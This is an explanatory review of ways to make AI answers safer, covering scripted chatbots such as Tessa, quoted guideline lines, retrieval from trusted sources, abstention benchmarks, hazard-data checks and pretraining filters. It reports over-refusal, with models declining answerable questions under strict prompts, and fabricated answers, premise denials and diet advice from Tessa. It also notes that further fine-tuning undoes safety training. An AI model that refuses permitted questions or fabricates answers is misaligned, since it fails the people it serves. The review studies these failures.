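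*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the decision is provisional and that Google has said it will appeal. Other German courts have also been moving toward liability. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary, but dismissed the case because the summary at issue wasn't false. A ruling from Hamm may soon bring the question of AI-generated claims before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

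Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) warns that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it stands. The article calculates that Google would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes every search brings up a summary. At the 51.5% rate Grossman and colleagues measured, the number would be closer to 8,000, and most of the errors would be harmless. Even so, Google couldn't have people check that many summaries.

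European law also regulates search companies directly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Google and Bing must assess and reduce serious risks from their search engines, and in March 2024 the European Commission asked both how they were dealing with false answers from generative AI. The EU's AI Act was of little use to the publishers in Munich, because the court found that it only allowed them to complain to a regulator. In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires search services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that a chatbot counts as a search service if it searches more than one website or database. A wrong cleaning tip is usually legal, so these duties would rarely apply to the accidents that attached warnings help to prevent.

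## Which designs bring back which safety properties?

The law rarely requires anyone to prevent a wrong cleaning tip, so safety depends largely on how developers build their systems. Designs that show text people have written or reviewed restore the most safety properties, but they can answer fewer questions. Systems that let a model write freely and then check the result can answer more, but the check catches only hazards that someone has listed or that a filter recognises. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by changing what it learns in training, but this doesn't remove that knowledge from documents the model reads later.

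### Fixed answers and the Tessa case

If experts write all of a chatbot's answers in advance, it can't generate dangerous advice that no one wrote. The experts can also put warnings in the answers that need them, and when they rewrite a bad answer, every later user gets the new one.

Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, began this way, with a scripted introduction and eight scripted conversations on subjects such as exercise and critical comments. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the script worked for 2,409 people, who sent 52,129 messages between September 2019 and May 2020.

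Most of the problems arose when people typed something unexpected. Tessa asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves. One wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and got the scripted reply "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another, asked for a small goal for healthy eating, typed "Don't eat" and was praised for their hard work. The team replaced that praise with a message thanking the user for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer encouraged not eating, but it still didn't respond to what the user had written.

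Finding such errors took up to 60 hours of reading over six months, plus eight meetings. The review seems to have worked, since the team found only a few minor errors across the 26,305 lines users typed after 10 March 2020. But the team judged the replies itself and didn't measure whether the changes helped anyone. Randomised trials did find Tessa effective under controlled conditions, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*.

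Chan and colleagues warn that possible conversations, and errors, multiply as a chat gets longer. If users can give five kinds of reply at each turn, a six-turn chat can go 5⁶ = 15,625 ways. Nobody can review them all, so scripted chatbots have to stay simple.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* objects that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm that judged whether a message was positive or negative and helped select a reply. But people had written the replies, so the software could choose the wrong one but couldn't write a new one.

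This changed in 2022, when Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that generated answers. *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (Michigan Public, 2023) reports that in May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It gave her tips on healthy eating and then, when she asked for details, a weight-loss target and a calorie limit. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after she sent it screenshots. Its statement, quoted in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), acknowledged that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information.

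Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the new feature. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would never have agreed. There had also been an earlier complaint that in October 2022 Tessa told the head of another charity to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this advice came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it.

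Cass removed the snack advice quickly, which shows that Tessa's text could still be corrected, but the people responsible for Tessa could no longer agree on who had written what. Fixed answers protect users only while somebody controls every change to them, including software upgrades. Maxwell pointed out that the diet tips might sound harmless to most people. An ordinary safety filter would probably have let them through, but a specialist reviewing them for Tessa's users would have stopped them.

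### Forms and approved lists

A form avoids many of Tessa's difficulties because users can't type whatever they like. Users of webPOISONCONTROL, an American website for people who may have been poisoned, identify the product by name, picture or barcode and enter details such as age, weight, amount and symptoms. The site then recommends staying at home, going to an emergency department or calling a poison centre.

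*How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree* (Chary, Reid and Litovitz, 2026) compared it with a simpler tool, PoisonHelp, on 800 cases that a poison centre had already handled. The table shows the percentage of cases that got each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Poison centre's staff | webPOISONCONTROL | PoisonHelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 93 | 62 | 17 |
| Go to an emergency department | 7 | 2 | 0 |
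| Call the poison centre | – | 36 | 83 |

The staff sent 60 people to hospital. webPOISONCONTROL would have kept three of them at home, and on review none of the three seems to have needed urgent care. Because it is this cautious, it would also have told 235 of the 740 people whom the staff kept at home to call first. PoisonHelp would have told 603 of the 740 to call.

The comparison comes from webPOISONCONTROL's own team, and toxicologists, who presumably make fewer mistakes than a frightened parent, entered the data. Chary and colleagues also excluded 96 people exposed to more than one substance, so the results don't show how either tool handles such cases.

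A recipe tool could restrict its inputs in a similar way by accepting only foods from an approved list. A list of forbidden items would have to include everything dangerous that a customer might type, and any omission would let a dangerous item through. Omitting a harmless food from the approved list would only stop a customer from using up some leftovers. The approved list doesn't make every answer safe, since some foods are poisonous when undercooked and many people have allergies. It also suits only narrow tools, because a general chatbot has to accept questions about bleach, including from people who have just spilled some.

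### Quoting the original lines

A model can also find text without rewriting it. *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot of this kind, built for doctors at a London hospital. The model first identifies which guideline a question is about. It then receives the guideline with numbered lines and returns the numbers of the lines that help answer the question. Software displays those lines in their original wording, so the doctor reads nothing that the model composed.

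The team also put the section's heading in front of every line. This small step could have prevented Google's error with the seizure advice if the heading contained the words "do not".

Two measures show how well the model chose its lines:

recall = relevant lines shown / all relevant lines

precision = relevant lines shown / all lines shown

On prepared questions about six guidelines, recall was 1.00, so the model missed nothing relevant. Precision averaged only 0.43 and fell to 0.10 for the guideline on swollen joints. The guidelines averaged 47 lines. If four lines were relevant, a precision of 0.10 would mean that the doctor saw about 40, and perfect recall is less impressive when the system shows most of the document.

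Seven doctors then rated 55 answers and found a major omission in two of them, so the perfect recall didn't fully hold in practice. They still found answers to three fixed questions faster with the chatbot, taking 34 seconds on average compared with 90 seconds without it.

Quoting again gives readers an identifiable source, limits answers to what someone has written, and lets the hospital correct a line once for everyone. It is less reliable at keeping warnings with the text they belong to. Ive and colleagues told the model to pick the minimum relevant lines, which can leave out a warning, just as most of Google's first-aid extracts left out the emergency number. Showing the lines around each selected one would help, but it would add reading, and a member of the public may not know which lines to skip, though a doctor would.

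### Writing from one trusted source

Most developers want a model that explains things in its own words, so they give it a reliable collection to write from. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, did this with LiverTox, a US government database on drugs that can damage the liver. Four models each answered 25 questions from retrieved passages. Three liver specialists, who didn't know which model had written which answer, found no statements unsupported by LiverTox in the 100 answers.

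GPT-4o made several such errors without the passages, and telling it to refer only to LiverTox didn't help. Its answer for the epilepsy drug phenytoin was that "according to the LiverTox database" the likelihood score was C. The actual LiverTox score is A, which marks a well-known cause of liver injury, so the answer understated a danger and attributed the mistake to a real, trustworthy source. Telling a model to use a source doesn't restore the identifiable source if the model can't read it.

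One hundred answers are too few to rule out rare errors. A system that made errors in 3% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making no errors in this test. The retriever found relevant passages for all 25 questions, so the test couldn't show what the models do when the database has no answer.

*An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) did test that, though on very few questions. Its model answered from the antibiotic guidelines of Oxford's hospitals. It attempted 186 of 200 simulated questions, and an automated judge rated 87% of those answers fully correct and 5% incorrect. Without the guidelines, the same small model got 11% fully right, and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, got 46%. Local advice depends on which bacteria are common in the area, so a model can hardly learn it from training alone.

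The test also included nine human-written questions that the guidelines didn't cover, and the model identified only five of them as uncovered. It was less accurate in complicated cases, such as patients with poor kidney function. A doctor using it would get good answers most of the time but couldn't rely on it to flag questions the guidelines don't cover.

### Declining when the documents have no answer

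A model that reliably declined in such cases would restore the empty result. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often 27 models do so. It used the video game Minecraft because players document it thoroughly and its makers keep adding to it. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 700 had an answer in that copy and 300 were about features that the wiki documented later.

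One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The old wiki listed only other kinds. Gemma 4 correctly answered that the documents didn't contain the information. Llama 3.3, without documents, made up a number. Qwen3 replied that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item, so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this a *premise denial*. It can be worse than admitting ignorance. If someone asked about a cleaning product released after the documents were written, a model could answer in the same way that no such product exists and there is nothing to worry about.

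A single search made models significantly better at admitting ignorance in 38 of 40 set-ups. Letting them search up to two more times made them significantly worse again in 30 of the 40, while their accuracy barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also made them worse at admitting ignorance. Perhaps more text makes a model more confident that it has what it needs. Larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at declining to answer. This suggests that the problem won't go away by itself, though a question about a game gives a model little reason to be careful.

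Declining too often is also a problem. When Thakur and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told models to answer only from the documents, the models declined many questions they could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the same tendency, especially in smaller models. Even a large Qwen model wrongly declined about 12% of the time.

A false document causes a different failure. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the right answer in each passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed the passage with four unhelpful ones. Instructing the small models it tested to decline when the evidence was misleading didn't work. Such an instruction is hard to follow because nothing in the altered passage shows that the answer is wrong. An enthusiast's page that fills a data void would cause the same difficulty.

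Declining is most useful when the model also refers the user to someone who can help. In Rutgers Health's account, the AI platform gave a pregnant woman the poison helpline's number instead of assessing the drug, which was probably the best answer available. Craig Smollin of the California Poison Control System told the Oakdale Leader that AI assistants can explain what a substance is but "can't safely evaluate an exposure". His organisation runs such a helpline, so it has an interest in this view, but its staff can also ask questions and call back.

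### Checking combinations against hazard data

Software could check mixtures against safety data sheets instead of relying on the model's judgement. Manufacturers use these sheets to describe their products' hazards, and one standard section lists materials that react dangerously with the product. A program could take the ingredients from a draft answer, match each one to a sheet, check every pair, and block the answer or add a warning if a pair reacts dangerously. The warning would cite the sheet, and correcting a sheet would correct every later answer that uses it.

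The design depends on complete data. In the Korean study of cleaning products, 34 of 267 had data sheets that didn't properly identify the ingredients. If that share held in general, a check of two random products would have full information on both only 76% of the time:

(233/267)² ≈ 0.76

For three products the figure drops to 66%, so the developer has to decide what happens when data are missing. DNA companies' software passes an order that matches nothing, which is why redesigned proteins could get through. A household checker should instead distinguish "these two are safe together" from "there is no information on one of these".

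Chemists have begun to build parts of such a system. *MolSafeEval* (2026) checks AI-designed molecules against a database of substances and their hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) covers extracting that information from data sheets. *QChunker* (2026) introduced a collection of documents on hazardous chemicals for testing RAG. A language model revised those documents and extracted the facts for the test questions, so a warning the model dropped might be missing from both the documents and the questions. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) called RAG for chemistry underdeveloped. No published test seems to cover ordinary people's questions about mixing household products.

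General safety filters don't need a list of reactions, but they are a poor substitute for one because they mainly detect harmful requests and harmful text, and a list of leftovers is neither. They work better against misuse. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, filtering the finished answers removed most of the harmful ones, but it raised many false alarms when the model had fetched a page. Fetching the page before the model received the request helped a little. A filter doesn't give the reader a source or a second opinion, and a blocked answer includes a warning only if someone has written one for that case.

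### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

All of these designs leave the model's stored knowledge unchanged. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text after filtering.

The filter first searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The stricter version discarded all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

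On questions about biology relevant to weapons, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when the questions didn't include a list of possible answers. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, but the filtered models remained resistant. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps.

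This protection weakens when a model can read the missing information, as it can with search. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract, because they could read facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, prevented this when an attacker only supplied the documents, but failed when the attacker also trained the model further.

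O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That may be too optimistic, since the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial did far better on computer tasks with models than with the internet alone. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company could keep dangerous but useful knowledge in a separate collection that only trusted users' models can read. This is more promising, because the knowledge would be in documents again, where the company can correct it, remove it or control who sees it.

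Filtering by keywords also discards warnings, because a public health page about a pathogen uses many of the same words as a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, this method preserves more of a model's useful knowledge and works better as models get larger.

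Filtering suits rare, precise knowledge that few people need. Filtering out pages about mixing bleach and ammonia would be a mistake, since most of them were written to stop people from doing it.

### Rewriting harmful text with its warnings

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful text but had a language model rewrite it. They told the model to explain the risks, put a caution before each sensitive idea, and write sentences that would be safe even when read alone. In effect, this attaches a warning to every sentence instead of every page. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The excerpt of this conversation in the paper leaves out the place and the year, so rewriting can lose facts as well as add context.

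The team turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into moral lessons. It trained small 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures and gave them some safety training. Then it trained them further on school mathematics, because even harmless training can weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

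| Text used in training | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Another method cut the rate to about 8%. The team put a marker into harmful passages during training. Later, when the model wrote an answer, software discarded the continuations that the marker was most likely to follow.

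The second row seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtering worked. They suggest that the results differ because the two teams wanted to prevent different things. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't state it. Complying with a harmful request is a tendency that doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may refuse better if it has learned what harm looks like. This explanation is plausible but untested. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked some of Maini's models and found that the filtered versions didn't consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones.

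Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, again found that models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any later safety training. With ordinary text generation, the safest models at that stage first saw the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of their training. When software also used the marker to steer the answers, introducing the rewritten material from the start of training worked best. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts safety judgements into the training text itself.

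These experiments used small models and counted answers to harmful requests. The bleach pages warn people who mean no harm, and the experiments didn't test whether a model trained on more warnings does this more often.

### The designs side by side

The entries in the table are judgements, based on the evidence above, about which properties each design brings back when it works as intended. "Partly" means that the answer depends on details, such as whether a quotation includes the line with the warning.

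| Design | Attached warning | Empty result | Identifiable source | Several documents | Can be corrected | Limit to written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quoted lines | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Writing from a trusted source | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Declining without support | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
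| Approved inputs | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Hazard-data check | Yes, for known pairs | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| General filters | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Filtered training text | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Rewritten training text | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

No design fully restores the user's choice between several documents, because every design is meant to save the user from reading them. Developers can add links, but few people follow them.

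Hehir asked a recipe tool for a drink made of water, bleach and ammonia. A tool that accepts only approved foods would reject the bleach and ammonia before the request reached a model. The user would get no recipe, but would also get no explanation unless the developer had written one, and might still mix the two chemicals.

A quoting system that searches poison centres' pages would probably find the rule against mixing the two products and show it with the centre's name. But a model that has to choose the fewest relevant lines might pick one about diluting bleach with water and leave out the one about ammonia. If the collection contained only cookbooks, the system should find nothing and decline, and the user wouldn't learn about the gas.

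With a hazard-data check, the model writes its recipe and the software then looks up the three pairs of ingredients. Water with bleach and water with ammonia both pass. Bleach with ammonia matches a known reaction, so the software withholds the recipe and shows the hazard and its source. If the user had typed two brand names that the software couldn't match to a data sheet, it would have found no dangerous pair. It would then have shown the recipe, unless the developer had set it to withhold recipes with unknown products.
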